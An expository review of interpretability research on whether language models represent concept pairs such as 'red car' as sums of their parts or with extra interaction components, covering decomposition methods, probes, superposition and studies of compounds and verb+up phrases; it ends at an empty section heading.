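# Familiar and novel concept combinations in language models: when a pair such as "red car" is not the sum of its parts

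## What it means to add concepts, and how to measure a departure from the sum

Language models turn text into vectors called activations, long lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, with one direction for the colour red, for example, and another for cars. When a text mentions a red car, the model might just add its vector for red to its vector for car, or it might also add a component that appears only for red cars.

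Language models may represent some concept pairs as the sum of their parts and others differently. One interpretation is that models add by default and develop specialised representations only for familiar pairs, those frequent in the training text. Novel pairs, which are rare or absent there, would remain plain sums. Alternatively, familiar pairs may also be sums, closeness in meaning between the parts may matter more than familiarity, or models may compute something extra for any pair when the task requires it. To choose among these accounts, we need to define "the sum" and measure how far a pair's representation departs from it. Some tests that appear to measure this departure do not.

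### From text to directions

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector. Each layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. The running total is the residual stream, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes as a shared channel. Attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLPs, small networks that transform the information at one position, both write to it. Most language models process text from left to right, so in "red car" the position of "car" is the first where the model can combine the two concepts.

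Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but adding layer outputs is different from adding concepts. A layer's output is a nonlinear function of its input, so the running total can contain a component that depends on "red" and "car" jointly.

A concept vector is a direction in the activations that represents one concept. Researchers usually compute it by subtracting one average activation from another. For example, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) takes the average over 243 texts that express a concept and subtracts the average over 243 neutral texts. The alternative is to train a linear probe, a classifier that learns a flat boundary between activations with the concept and activations without it. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the direction perpendicular to that boundary is then used as the concept vector.

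Both recipes rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions and activations as weighted sums of those directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) repeats the best-known illustration, from older word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation equals a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that a probe vector can recover each strength, up to a small error, as a dot product. The vector that represents a concept can differ from the probe that best recovers its strength. For example, the feature vectors for "cat" and "happy" can point in partly similar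 directions, and a probe for "cat" still works perfectly if it is at right angles to the vector for "happy".

A model with a few thousand dimensions has to represent far more concepts than that. It can do so through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of features a layer can store and linearly read back grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, though the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of features active together. This overlap is independent of any departure from the sum, though the two are easy to confuse. Even if the directions for red and car overlap, "red car" can still be exactly red plus car.

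A plain sum of concept vectors cannot record how the concepts are related, whichever directions represent them. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) imagine one scene with a duck perched on a capybara and another with the capybara perched on the duck. Duck plus capybara is the same vector in both cases. Similarly, swapping the colours in a text with a red car and a blue house leaves the sum of the four concepts unchanged. To distinguish the two versions, the model needs binding, a record of which attribute belongs to which object. A sum would be enough for a single red car, because there is nothing to confuse. Whether the model still represents anything beyond the sum in that case is an empirical question.

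### Splitting four vectors into effects

Take four prompts that differ only in whether they contain each concept: "the red car", "the red thing", "the new car", "the new thing". Read the activation at the last token of each and call the four vectors h11 (both concepts), h10 (red alone), h01 (car alone) and h00 (neither). Let a be +1 when red is present and −1 when it is absent, and let b do the same for car. Then every one of the four vectors has the form

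h = m + aA + bB + abI

with

- m = (h11 + h10 + h01 + h00) / 4
- A = (h11 + h10 − h01 − h00) / 4
- B = (h11 − h10 + h01 − h00) / 4
- I = (h11 − h10 − h01 + h00) / 4

Here m is the baseline, A is the separate effect of red, B is the separate effect of car, and I is the interaction term. The interaction term compares the change that red makes when there is a car, h11 − h01, with the change it makes when there is none, h10 − h00. If the two changes are equal, I is zero and the pair is the sum of the baseline and the two separate effects. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, uses this split on three small language models.

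As a made-up example in three dimensions, let h00 = (0, 0, 0), h10 = (2, 0, 0), h01 = (0, 3, 0) and h11 = (2, 3, 1). Red changes the first coordinate, car changes the second, and the third is nonzero only for a red car. The formulas give m = (1, 1.5, 0.25), A = (1, 0, 0.25), B = (0, 1.5, 0.25) and I = (0, 0, 0.25).

The additive prediction for the pair is m + A + B = (2, 3, 0.75), and the actual vector exceeds it by I. If we instead start from the "neither" baseline and add the changes that "red" and "car" each make on their own, the prediction is (2, 3, 0) and the leftover is (0, 0, 1), which is 4I. Both conventions are sound, but their leftovers can't be compared directly.

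To put a size on the interaction, Shu divides its squared length by the squared lengths of all three effects together. In the example that is 0.0625 / (1.0625 + 2.3125 + 0.0625), or about 2 percent. The denominator, 3.4375, is also the average squared distance of the four vectors from their mean, so the share is a genuine fraction of how much the vectors vary. (Shares in real models run from under a tenth to more than four fifths, depending on the task.)

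A small interaction share does not rule out a direction reserved for the pair. Here the interaction share is only two percent, even though the third coordinate is a pure marker for red cars. The split spreads such a marker across four terms. A quantity that is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise equals (1 + a + b + ab) / 4, so a quarter of it goes to the baseline, a quarter to each separate effect and a quarter to the interaction term.

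With four prompts, the split also cannot show which combination is the exception, because the term abI has the same length in all four and changes only its sign. If the prompts cross red and blue with car and truck, a special vector for "red truck" (perhaps because of fire engines) produces an interaction as long as an equally long special vector for "red car" would.

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) studied phrases that cross several colours with several objects in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. They call a set of vectors decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per factor, here colour and object. They prove that a set is decomposable exactly when the difference between two phrases does not depend on the part they share, so "red car" minus "blue car" must equal "red house" minus "blue house". This condition is demanding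 because the hundred vectors for ten colours and ten objects could span 100 dimensions, but a decomposable set spans at most 19. Any use of the other 81 must come from interactions, which are effects specific to a particular pairing of colour and object.

The separate effects in such a table are averages, so they depend on which other words are in the table. Trager and colleagues give an example that combines the colours blue, red and green with the nouns bike and house, where "green house" has a meaning of its own. The estimate for green is the average of its two phrases minus the average of all six, so it includes a third of whatever is peculiar to "green house". They suggest giving such a phrase less weight. More generally, an interaction term has a value only relative to a chosen set of alternatives, and may change if the set does.

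### When an interaction counts as a dedicated representation

Any four vectors satisfy the formula above, which statisticians call the functional analysis of variance. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a three-factor version in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* and stress that it is an exact identity rather than an approximation. Because the formula always holds, we learn little from finding that a model "has an interaction term". The important questions are whether the term is larger than any network would produce, where it points, and whether the model uses it.

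The size of an interaction should not be judged against zero, because networks can learn a small interaction even when the data contain none. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks with one hidden layer on artificial languages they fully controlled. Each observation combined a word form with a grammatical class and a context, and the network had to predict the next token. In some of these languages, form and class contributed to the prediction additively, with no effect specific to their combination. Networks with a ReLU, a step that sets negative values to zero, still learned a slight interaction, with a median of about 0.6 percent of the representation in the widest networks. The measured value was significantly different from zero in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Networks without this nonlinear step cannot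 learn an interaction at any width, because a linear function of a sum is itself a sum. Real language models have many nonlinear steps, so almost every pair will show some interaction, whether or not it is familiar.

The direction of the interaction term matters because the term can be nonzero without introducing a new direction. Suppose the vector for "red car" is the plain sum shrunk by a tenth, (1.8, 2.7, 0) instead of (2, 3, 0). The interaction term is then (−0.05, −0.075, 0), which lies entirely in the plane of red and car, so the model has only weakened two existing components slightly. A dedicated representation, by contrast, is a direction that the model uses for one particular pair, in addition to the directions of its parts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of linearity. Under directional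 linearity, a change of concept always moves the vector in the same direction, but possibly by different amounts. Additive linearity also requires the amount to be the same every time. If red shifts cars by two units and apples by one, along the same direction, the code is directional but not additive, and that difference wouldn't count as a dedicated representation of red cars.

Arora and colleagues give a good reason to check whether a model uses the interactions between concepts. Their prompts contained three months, and the task was to apply the interval between the first two to the third. All the pairwise interactions had a clear geometric structure, organised by the difference between the months. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers subtracted the interaction between the first and second months in the middle layers, but subtracting either of the other two had almost no effect.

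### Why a probe for "red and car" proves little

A linear probe may be able to distinguish texts about red cars from texts about other red things, other cars and neither. That success on its own does not show that the model has a "red car" feature, so the probe cannot replace the four-way split.

The conclusion does not follow, because a probe can also detect red cars in a purely additive code. Removing the third coordinate from the worked example gives such a code: (0, 0) for neither, (2, 0) for red, (0, 3) for car and (2, 3) for both. A probe that adds half of the first coordinate to a third of the second gives scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so any threshold between 1 and 2 detects red cars without error. The probe only counts how many of the two concepts are present, and the code contains nothing about their combination.

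*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) distinguishes two senses in which a feature can be linearly represented. A feature is weakly linearly represented if a threshold along some direction separates the inputs where it is present from those where it is absent. It is ε-linearly represented if its value, 1 for present and 0 for absent, can be read off along some direction with an error below ε on every input. The additive code represents "red and car" in the weak sense, but not in the second sense for any small ε. In an additive code, the score for both concepts plus the score for neither must equal the sum of the scores for each alone, as in 2 + 0 = 1 + 1. A perfect reading of "red and car" would need 1 + 0 to equal 0 + 0. The closest an additive code can get is −¼ for neither concept, ¼ for each alone and ¾ for both, an error of ¼ in every case.

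So a probe demonstrates an interaction if it reads the value of the conjunction with an error of less than a quarter in all four cases. A probe that detects "exactly one of red and car" also demonstrates an interaction, because the same equation prevents a threshold from separating the two single-concept scores from the other two. The accuracy of a thresholded "red and car" probe does not demonstrate an interaction.

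Even an accurate reading of the value doesn't show that a network has a dedicated representation of the pair. A single ReLU neuron can compute a conjunction: given red plus car minus 1 as input, it outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per pair would take a very large number of neurons, but Hänni and colleagues show that a network can use far fewer. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the concepts, and a probe reads off a pair by averaging over the neurons whose subsets contain both of its members. They also prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough and few concepts are active at a time, then with high probability a linear read-off exists for every pair of its inputs. Conjunctions can therefore be readable even in a network that has never been trained on text and so has no familiar pairs.

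A fairer test removes the contributions of the parts before probing. Houghton and colleagues did this for words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They compared uses of the same word only with each other, so that the word's identity could not help the probe, and they removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. If representations were sums of word and class, nothing would remain to distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb. In Pythia 1.4B, the largest model they probed, a probe on the remainder was still 94 percent accurate, against 50 percent with shuffled labels. This is evidence of an interaction between word and class, which a probe on the raw activations could not provide. It does not show whether the interaction is related to frequency.

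### Two measures of consistency across contexts

If a model has a fixed representation for a pair, that representation should be much the same wherever the pair occurs. This is why cross-context consistency is of interest. It is the similarity between vectors for the same pair when the surrounding text changes, but the term doesn't specify which vector to compare.

Pair consistency is the average cosine similarity between the whole pair vectors (h11) for "red car" in several contexts, taken over all pairs of contexts. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Interaction consistency is the same average for the interaction terms, computed by running all four prompts in each context.

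The two can disagree completely. Suppose the first context is the worked example. The second is the same except that the third coordinate of "red car" is −1 instead of 1. In the third, the surrounding text shifts all four vectors by (−4, −3, 0).

| Context | Vector for "red car" | Interaction term | Pair vector: cosine with context 1 | Interaction term: cosine with context 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
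| 1 | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 0.25) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 3, −1) | (0, 0, −0.25) | 0.86 | −1 |
| 3 | (−2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.25) | −0.36 | 1 |

Between contexts 1 and 2, the pair vector looks stable, but the interaction, the only part of it specific to the pair, has reversed. Between contexts 1 and 3, the pair vector looks very different, but the interaction is unchanged because a shift common to all four prompts cancels in the formula for I.

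Pair consistency has the more serious weakness here, because a pure sum of two stable parts scores a perfect 1 with no interaction between them. It also reflects whatever all activations have in common. Arora and colleagues note that activations grow a great deal with depth, mostly because their mean grows. Houghton and colleagues had to rescale every dimension because a few with very large means and variances would have dominated the rest. A cosine of 0.9 between two occurrences of "red car" therefore means little without the cosine for two unrelated phrases in the same contexts.

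Interaction consistency avoids these problems, but when the interaction is tiny, its direction is mostly noise, and so is the cosine. To address this, Houghton and colleagues divide the contexts into two halves, estimate the interaction in each, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Noise that differs between the halves cancels out. They repeat the division two hundred times to see whether the dot product reliably exceeds zero. However, the dot product depends on both the size and the stability of the interaction, so a small, stable interaction can score the same as a large one that varies. It seems best to report both the cosine and the size.

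Other studies compare offsets, the differences between two concepts' vectors. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses a parallelism score, which measures whether these offsets keep the same direction across contexts. In the notation used here, the offset that red produces for cars, h11 − h01, equals 2(A + I). Because this offset combines the separate effect of red (A) with the interaction (I), its consistency does not measure either one alone.

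The range of contexts matters as much as the choice of vector. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision models on changes such as two to three, shown as dots, fingers, handwritten digits or spheres. They compared each difference vector with the average of the others, using randomly paired images as the baseline. The direction from two to three beat the baseline in every case within one kind of image, but in only 47 percent of cases across kinds. A study of "red car" that varies only the verb after it could find similar stability without revealing that it is limited to similar contexts.

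### Familiar, related and idiomatic pairs

"Familiar combination" can suggest several properties of a pair at once. Frequency is how often the pair occurs in the training text. Relatedness is how close its parts are in meaning, or how typical one is of the other. Idiomatic meaning is the meaning a reader could not work out from the parts. The labels below are ordinary judgements rather than counts, but they show that a pair can have some of these properties without the others.

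| Pair | Frequent | Parts related | Idiomatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red car | yes | weakly | no |
| red wine | yes | yes | no |
| vermilion tomato | no | yes | no |
| vermilion carburettor | no | no | no |
| Red Cross | yes | no | yes |
| red herring | yes | no | yes |

Phrases like "red car", where the sum of the parts would be enough to give the meaning, test the view that familiarity creates dedicated representations better than "Red Cross" or "red herring" do. The sum does not contain the meanings of those two phrases, a humanitarian organisation and a false clue. A model that has learned these meanings must therefore depart from the sum, however rarely the phrases occur.

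Linguists have argued over the same distinction in people. The usage-based school, as Houghton and colleagues summarise it, holds that speakers store frequent phrases whole even when their meaning is entirely regular. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026), cites the well-known finding that speakers slur "don't" more in "I don't know" than in "I don't go", which is hard to explain if "don't" has one representation everywhere. The opposing view is that speakers store only what they cannot derive. Some usage-based linguists add that a phrase has to be stored before its meaning can drift from that of its parts. If they are right, frequent phrases are more likely to become idiomatic, and an unselected list of common phrases will contain many idioms.

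A common measure of a word pair's frequency is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the base-2 logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) uses it to show that its noun phrases are novel. Their PMI averages −1.03, which means the words occur together about half as often as they would by chance. Two-word concepts from the knowledge base ConceptNet average 5.78, or some 55 times chance. But PMI does not measure how many times a pair appeared in a model's training data. Two words that each make up a thousandth of a text, and form a pair that makes up a millionth, have a PMI of zero. Two words that each make up only a millionth can form a pair a hundred times rarer than that and have a PMI above 13. PMI also rises with relatedness, since words for related things tend to occur together.

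A novel pair can also differ in meaning from what its parts suggest. The title of *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* gives the standard example, in which apples are typically red but peeling one removes that property. Its benchmark tests models on properties that a combination loses in this way and on properties that emerge only in the combination. A reader who has never seen the phrase "peeled apple" can infer the loss from knowing what peeling does. If a model does the same, its vector for a phrase it has hardly ever seen may well depart from the sum, for reasons unrelated to idiom or storage.

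## The view that familiar pairs get their own representation

The idea that models add by default and make exceptions for familiar pairs depends on three premises. First, adding requires only the vectors the model already has for the parts, and it works for pairs that never appeared in training. Second, some pairs predict what comes next in ways that their parts don't, so a plain sum leads to worse predictions after them. Third, a correction for such a pair lowers the training loss in proportion to how often the pair occurs. If all three hold, "vermilion carburettor" should be represented as a plain sum, and "red wine" as the same kind of sum plus a component specific to that pair.

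This interpretation has no clear originator, at least for language models. The closest published statement is about verbs followed by "up", such as "pick up". *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* applies the usage-based theory of human language to models. In this theory, a phrase is compositional when it is rare and becomes less so as it becomes more frequent or more predictable. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, suggest something similar about chains of facts. They hypothesize that a model's basic units are whatever training has represented well, and that the model composes the rest. Applying either idea to "red car" is an extrapolation.

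### Why adding is the cheap default

Suppose a model has to represent every pair of 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns. If it represents a pair by adding the directions for its two words, it needs one direction per word, or 11,000 in all. If it gives each pair its own direction, it needs 1,000 × 10,000, or 10 million. A new adjective requires one more direction in the first case and 10,000 more in the second.

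Superposition can make room for 10 million directions, because a position in a text rarely completes more than one adjective-noun pair, but learning them is harder. A model can learn a separate direction for vermilion carburettors only from text about vermilion carburettors, and there is hardly any. It can learn the direction for vermilion from text about anything vermilion.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, compares the two kinds of code using coloured shapes, an example that goes back to a 1989 paper by Thorpe. In the first code, each combination of colour and shape has its own neuron. In the second, each colour and each shape has a neuron, and an object activates one of each. With four colours and four shapes, the first code needs 16 neurons and the second needs 8.

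Unlike a code built from parts, the code with one neuron per pair can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusing them with a blue circle and a red square. It also lets a later neuron select any set of objects in a single linear step, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. A code built from parts cannot support that selection, for the same reason that an additive code cannot support a probe for "exactly one of red and car".

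Olah also describes a problem with probes that is the reverse of the "red and car" problem. A linear probe for "red" would work on the code with one neuron per pair, even though that code has no feature for red, because the probe could add up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. So a successful probe for red doesn't show that a model builds its representations of red objects from parts.

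On Olah's account, composing features and packing them into superposition compete for the same space. A group of m neurons that are either on or off has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item is ever present at a time, each item needs just one pattern, so m neurons can distinguish up to 2^m items. Four neurons are then enough for all 16 coloured shapes, although reading them out takes a nonlinear step.

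Networks can do some of both because most combinations of features rarely occur, so the patterns for those combinations are free for other uses, which could include a few dedicated representations of pairs. The note doesn't propose that networks represent everything by its parts and add separate representations for some pairs, but its argument allows for this.

### When an extra component is worth having

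If a language model's final activation for "red car" is just the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "car", then "red" multiplies the odds of one next word against another by the same factor whichever noun it modifies. This is because the model computes a score for each possible next token by taking dot products with the final activation (ignoring a rescaling step just before), and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. When the activation is a sum, each score is also a sum, and the exponential turns that sum into a product. A separate vector for the pair could change the odds in a way specific to "red car".

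Suppose that, compared with a neutral phrase, "red" doubles the odds that the next word is "vinegar" rather than "was", and "wine" multiplies them by 50. After "red wine", a plain sum gives a factor of 100. If the true factor is 1,000, because recipes often call for red wine vinegar, the sum is too low by a factor of ten. The error comes from the habits of recipe writers, not from anything irregular in the meaning of "red wine". By the last layer, the model needs an interaction term to get this right, although earlier layers could still hold a plain sum.

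Knowledge of the world creates similar gaps. Ciapparelli's doctoral thesis, *Multiple Routes to Conceptual Combination*, repeats Murphy's (1988) example that losing money is typical of empty stores, but not of stores or of empty things. The example also shows a limit of the second premise, because a model could infer this property without having seen the phrase, as with the peeled apple. Storing something for a pair helps only with what the model cannot work out from the parts with little computation.

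The third premise describes a trade-off, which an inequality can illustrate. A dedicated direction for a pair lowers the model's average prediction error if

p × g > c

where

- p is the pair's frequency, as a fraction of all token positions
- g is the gain per occurrence, meaning how much the direction reduces the prediction error when the pair occurs
- c is the interference cost, meaning how much the direction raises the average error per token because it overlaps with other features.

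If g were 0.5 bits and c were one ten-millionth of a bit (both values are invented), a pair would have to occur more than once in five million tokens to get its own representation. The average gain per token would be five times c for a pair that occurs once in a million tokens, but only a twentieth of c for one that occurs once in a hundred million. In a training text of 300 billion tokens, the threshold would be 60,000 occurrences, so only very common pairs would qualify. If c were ten times smaller, the threshold would be 6,000.

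Frequency alone isn't enough on this account. If the gain is zero, a dedicated direction is never worthwhile, however common the pair is. If the gain is 2 bits instead of 0.5, as it might be for an idiom, the pair needs to occur only once in 20 million tokens to justify one. A fair test of the interpretation therefore has to compare frequent and rare pairs with similar gains, because comparing common phrases with strange ones confounds frequency (p) with gain (g).

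The interference caused by giving a pair its own feature also varies from pair to pair. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, the interference between them can be constructive instead of just adding noise. A feature for "red car" is correlated with the features for red and for car because it is active only when both of them are, so its overlap with them may do little harm or even help. The threshold could then be much lower than if the interference were equally harmful for every pair, and far more pairs could have their own representations.

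### How early layers join two words

For a pair to have its own component, some part of the network must respond to the two words together. An attention head can copy information about "red" to the position of "car". A neuron in the following MLP can then fire only when both inputs are present, because neither can overcome its negative bias alone. The neuron therefore produces an interaction term when it adds its output direction to the residual stream.

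In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied 21 compound words in Pythia, a family of open models. They chose compounds such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something quite different together than apart. The model's vocabulary treats "social security" as two tokens, so the model has to combine them itself. For each compound, the researchers searched for neurons that fire on the compound but not when either word has a different neighbour.

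They found many individual neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Someone who looked only at the 20 texts that activate it most would miss this variety.

A combination of neurons does identify the compound. Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from the same layer that each respond to "social security" and to many other phrases. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. The compound therefore has the direction that the interpretation requires, although it has no neuron to itself.

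This arrangement suits phrases because only one two-word sequence can end at any given position, so the model never has to represent two there at once. Gurnee and colleagues believe that merging tokens in this way is one of the main functions of early layers. In support, they found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an idealised phrase detector would.

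These results make the mechanism plausible, but they don't connect it to frequency. All 21 compounds have meanings that differ from the sum of their parts, so the gain is probably large for each of them. The study also has no comparison set of rare phrases, which matters because Hänni and colleagues showed that conjunctions can be readable even in a layer with random weights.

Comparing models of different sizes could also test this view. A larger model has more room, so interference should do less harm and rarer pairs should get their own representation. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a related hypothesis, that larger models learn increasingly rare features. But their probes for compound words needed a similar number of neurons in small and large models, and they suggest that even the small models had learned these compounds. If so, only rarer compounds could reveal an effect of size.

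### A direct route and a step-by-step route

If models store some combinations and compute others, we might be able to observe them using two different procedures for similar-looking tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for this in 18 two-step tasks. In one, the model gets a film's title and must give its director's birth year. In another, it gets an English word and must give the Spanish for its opposite, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". The prompt contained ten solved examples that showed only inputs and final answers.

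The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens rank highest there. If "authentic" ranks first at an earlier layer than "auténtico" does, the model has probably gone through the intermediate step. They scored each example by the best rank that an intermediate answer reached in any layer. They counted only examples where the model could do both the individual steps and the whole chain.

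Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters used both procedures. It nearly always computed the opposite before the Spanish word. For directors' birth years, it nearly always produced the right year with no detectable trace of the director. Across all examples, 82 percent had either a very low score (below 0.1) or a high one (at least 0.5), so mixtures were uncommon. Both routes worked, and the score was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22).

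The geometry of the task was a much better predictor. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a single vector that should give the final answer's vector when added to the input's embedding. The better this worked, the more the model used the direct route (r² = 0.65). Other Llama and OLMo models gave similar results. The correlation for the 3-billion-parameter model is based on only 12 tasks because the model solved too few examples in the other six.

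The direct route resembles a dedicated representation of a pair, but the pair is two functions, "director of" and "birth year of". The model seems to have one vector for the combined function in addition to whatever it has for each step. This vector is the same for every film, so it isn't a separate record for each one. A single vector may also fit well partly because birth years are very similar to each other as outputs, regardless of what the model has stored.

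The predictor in this study was geometry, not frequency. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the geometry comes from training, and texts that mention a film and a year together could plausibly produce a direct link. But it is unclear whether such co-occurrence explains the difference between film directors and Spanish opposites. Some functions may simply be easier to express as one vector.

The same experiments weaken the premise that composition automatically covers unseen combinations. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter model failed between 20 and 100 percent of the chains whose individual steps it could solve. In tests on four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. It was 18 percent for o4-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering. These failures show that a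 model can handle the parts and still fail to combine them, but they don't show that addition fails for "red car", because chaining two facts is harder than combining a colour with an object.

### Familiar and novel compound words

Compound nouns allow a more direct comparison between familiar and novel combinations. The word "snowman" doesn't state how the snow and the man are related, so a reader has to infer that the man is made of snow. In *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models*, Ciapparelli, Zarbo and Marelli (2025) tested for these relations in the vectors of BERT-base, which uses the context on both sides of a word, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

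In one study, researchers replaced each compound with a paraphrase such as "man made of snow" and measured how much the model's vector changed. If the model correctly represents how the words in a compound are related, a good paraphrase should change the vector less than a bad one. The vector did change less when people found the paraphrase more plausible. This pattern held for both existing and novel compounds, but it was substantially weaker for novel ones. Older models that learn a word's meaning from the words that appear near it did better on novel compounds than the two language models.

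Ciapparelli's thesis reports the same reversal. Language models did markedly better on familiar compounds than simpler models that combine the two words' vectors with an explicit function, but worse on novel ones. Ciapparelli draws a stronger conclusion, taking the drop as a sign that language models struggle when they have to actually combine the meanings of the two words.

Simpler models did better than the language models on the same novel compounds, so the drop is hard to explain as noise alone. People may disagree more about what a novel compound means, but that would weaken the results for any model. The simpler models' success suggests that the words themselves contain enough information to work out a good part of the relation, and that the language models didn't make full use of it.

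The reversal fits the interpretation quite well. A plain sum of "snow" and "man" doesn't include the relation "made of", so a model that only adds should do poorly on this test unless it has stored something about the particular compound. But the test only compares existing compounds with novel ones and doesn't measure frequency on a scale. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as how well their parts go together and whether they name a real thing. The drop may well be smaller in current models, since BERT dates from 2018 and Llama 2 from 2023.

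Part of the interpretation's appeal comes from the unsettled idea that people store familiar phrases whole. In another chapter, Ciapparelli reanalysed four brain-imaging studies that used two-word combinations to test whether brain activity matched vectors for the combination as a single unit or vectors built from its parts. Ciapparelli found no evidence for single-unit representations, but several analyses pointed to representations built from the parts in one region, the left inferior frontal gyrus.

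### What is specific to a word in a grammatical class

The studies so far infer dedicated representations from what models can do or from which neurons fire. Houghton and colleagues directly measured the interaction between the parts of a pair, although their pairs consist of a word and a grammatical class rather than two concepts. They used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. For each, they split the average vectors into an effect of the word, an effect of the class and an interaction.

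In all six models, the interaction started close to zero at the embedding layer and grew with depth. At the deepest layer, it made up 10 to 25 percent of the three effects combined for nouns and verbs, and 5 to 9 percent for subjects and objects. Those shares leave out variation between contexts, which accounts for most of the differences between individual activations. The interaction made up only 2 to 8 percent of the total variation.

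Houghton and colleagues calculated how much of the interaction lies in the space spanned by all the word and class effects, where it would fall if it only stretched or shrank the parts. For nouns and verbs, the share was 11 to 24 percent, several times more than chance. Most of the interaction therefore points in other directions, so the models were not just scaling the existing components up or down.

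The interaction also doesn't come mainly from the words that precede a noun or a verb. "The" often comes before the noun "walk" and "to" before the verb, so the model might be carrying over information from the preceding position. A linear map trained on other words to estimate this carry-over accounted for 8 to 21 percent of the interaction at the deepest layer, and a nonlinear map gave nearly the same result.

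These findings are good evidence that models represent more than the sum of the parts even for regular uses of ordinary words, but much weaker evidence about familiarity. Houghton and colleagues required at least ten uses of each word in each class in their sample of sentences, but did not compare frequent combinations with rare ones. In their artificial languages, every form occurred exactly 24 times in every class, so differences in frequency cannot explain the small interactions that appeared in the additive languages.

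One comparison in the study bears on exposure. Three of the six models are Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens. The other three are BabyLMs, trained on about 3 billion tokens, counting repeats of a small corpus meant to resemble the language available to children. The noun-verb interaction was about 23 to 25 percent in the Pythia models and 10 to 13 percent in the BabyLMs, even though the two families have matching widths. The models with more exposure had larger interactions, as the interpretation predicts, but the two families also learned from very different texts.

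The artificial languages also support the idea that pair-specific information competes for space. When the researchers built a real interaction into a language, it took up a larger share of the representation in networks with wider hidden layers. Narrow networks lost part of the interaction when it needed more directions than they had, and their representations depended more on the form, which is the same in every class. If language models behave the same way, a shortage of space should make them rely more on the parts.

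### A study that counts the phrases

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* tests the effect of frequency directly. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish the preposition "up" from other words in the same sentences, then applied it to "up" in phrases such as "pick up" and "clean up". If a model builds these phrases from a verb and a fixed "up", the probe should recognise "up" equally well in all of them, but if frequent phrases develop their own representations, it should recognise "up" less well in more frequent phrases.

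The team tested OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, on 4,081 different phrases, and three BabyLMs on 1,039. For each phrase, they recorded its frequency in the training text or a close substitute, and its predictability, meaning how likely "up" is to follow the verb. A rare verb may almost always come with "up", making the phrase predictable but infrequent, while a common verb may form a frequent phrase with "up" and still usually appear without it. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each measure with the other held constant.

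Higher frequency and higher predictability both lowered the score in every model. In OLMo-3, an increase of one standard deviation in log frequency reduced the probe's odds of detecting "up" by a factor of about 2.7, and the same increase in log predictability reduced them by a factor of about 15. In the BabyLMs, frequency had the larger effect. The decline was gradual, with no sharp division between stored and computed phrases. It also started from a very high level, and in all four models the probe still assigned a high probability to "up" in a typical phrase.

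"Up" means something different in "give up" than in "walk up the hill", so the probe might have detected only this difference in meaning. To check, the researchers trained another probe whose examples of "up" included the letters inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The effect of frequency reappeared in all four models. Predictability still lowered the score in OLMo-3, but it had no effect in the smallest BabyLM and raised the score in the largest.

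That makes a simple difference in word sense a less likely explanation, but idioms remain a problem. "Give up" is both frequent and idiomatic, and its idiomatic meaning could push the vector for "up" away from all the examples in the probe's training set, including the ones in "cup". The probe also doesn't isolate the interaction between the verb and "up". The verb has its own effect on the activation at "up", and if common verbs shift that activation in a direction that lowers the probe's score, the score will fall as frequency rises, even if every phrase is a plain sum.

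The four-way split could solve this second problem because it removes the separate effect of the verb. As it stands, the study provides the most direct link between frequency and a change in representation, but it covers only one English construction and doesn't show that the change is a departure from the sum of the parts.

### Recall or a different way of combining?

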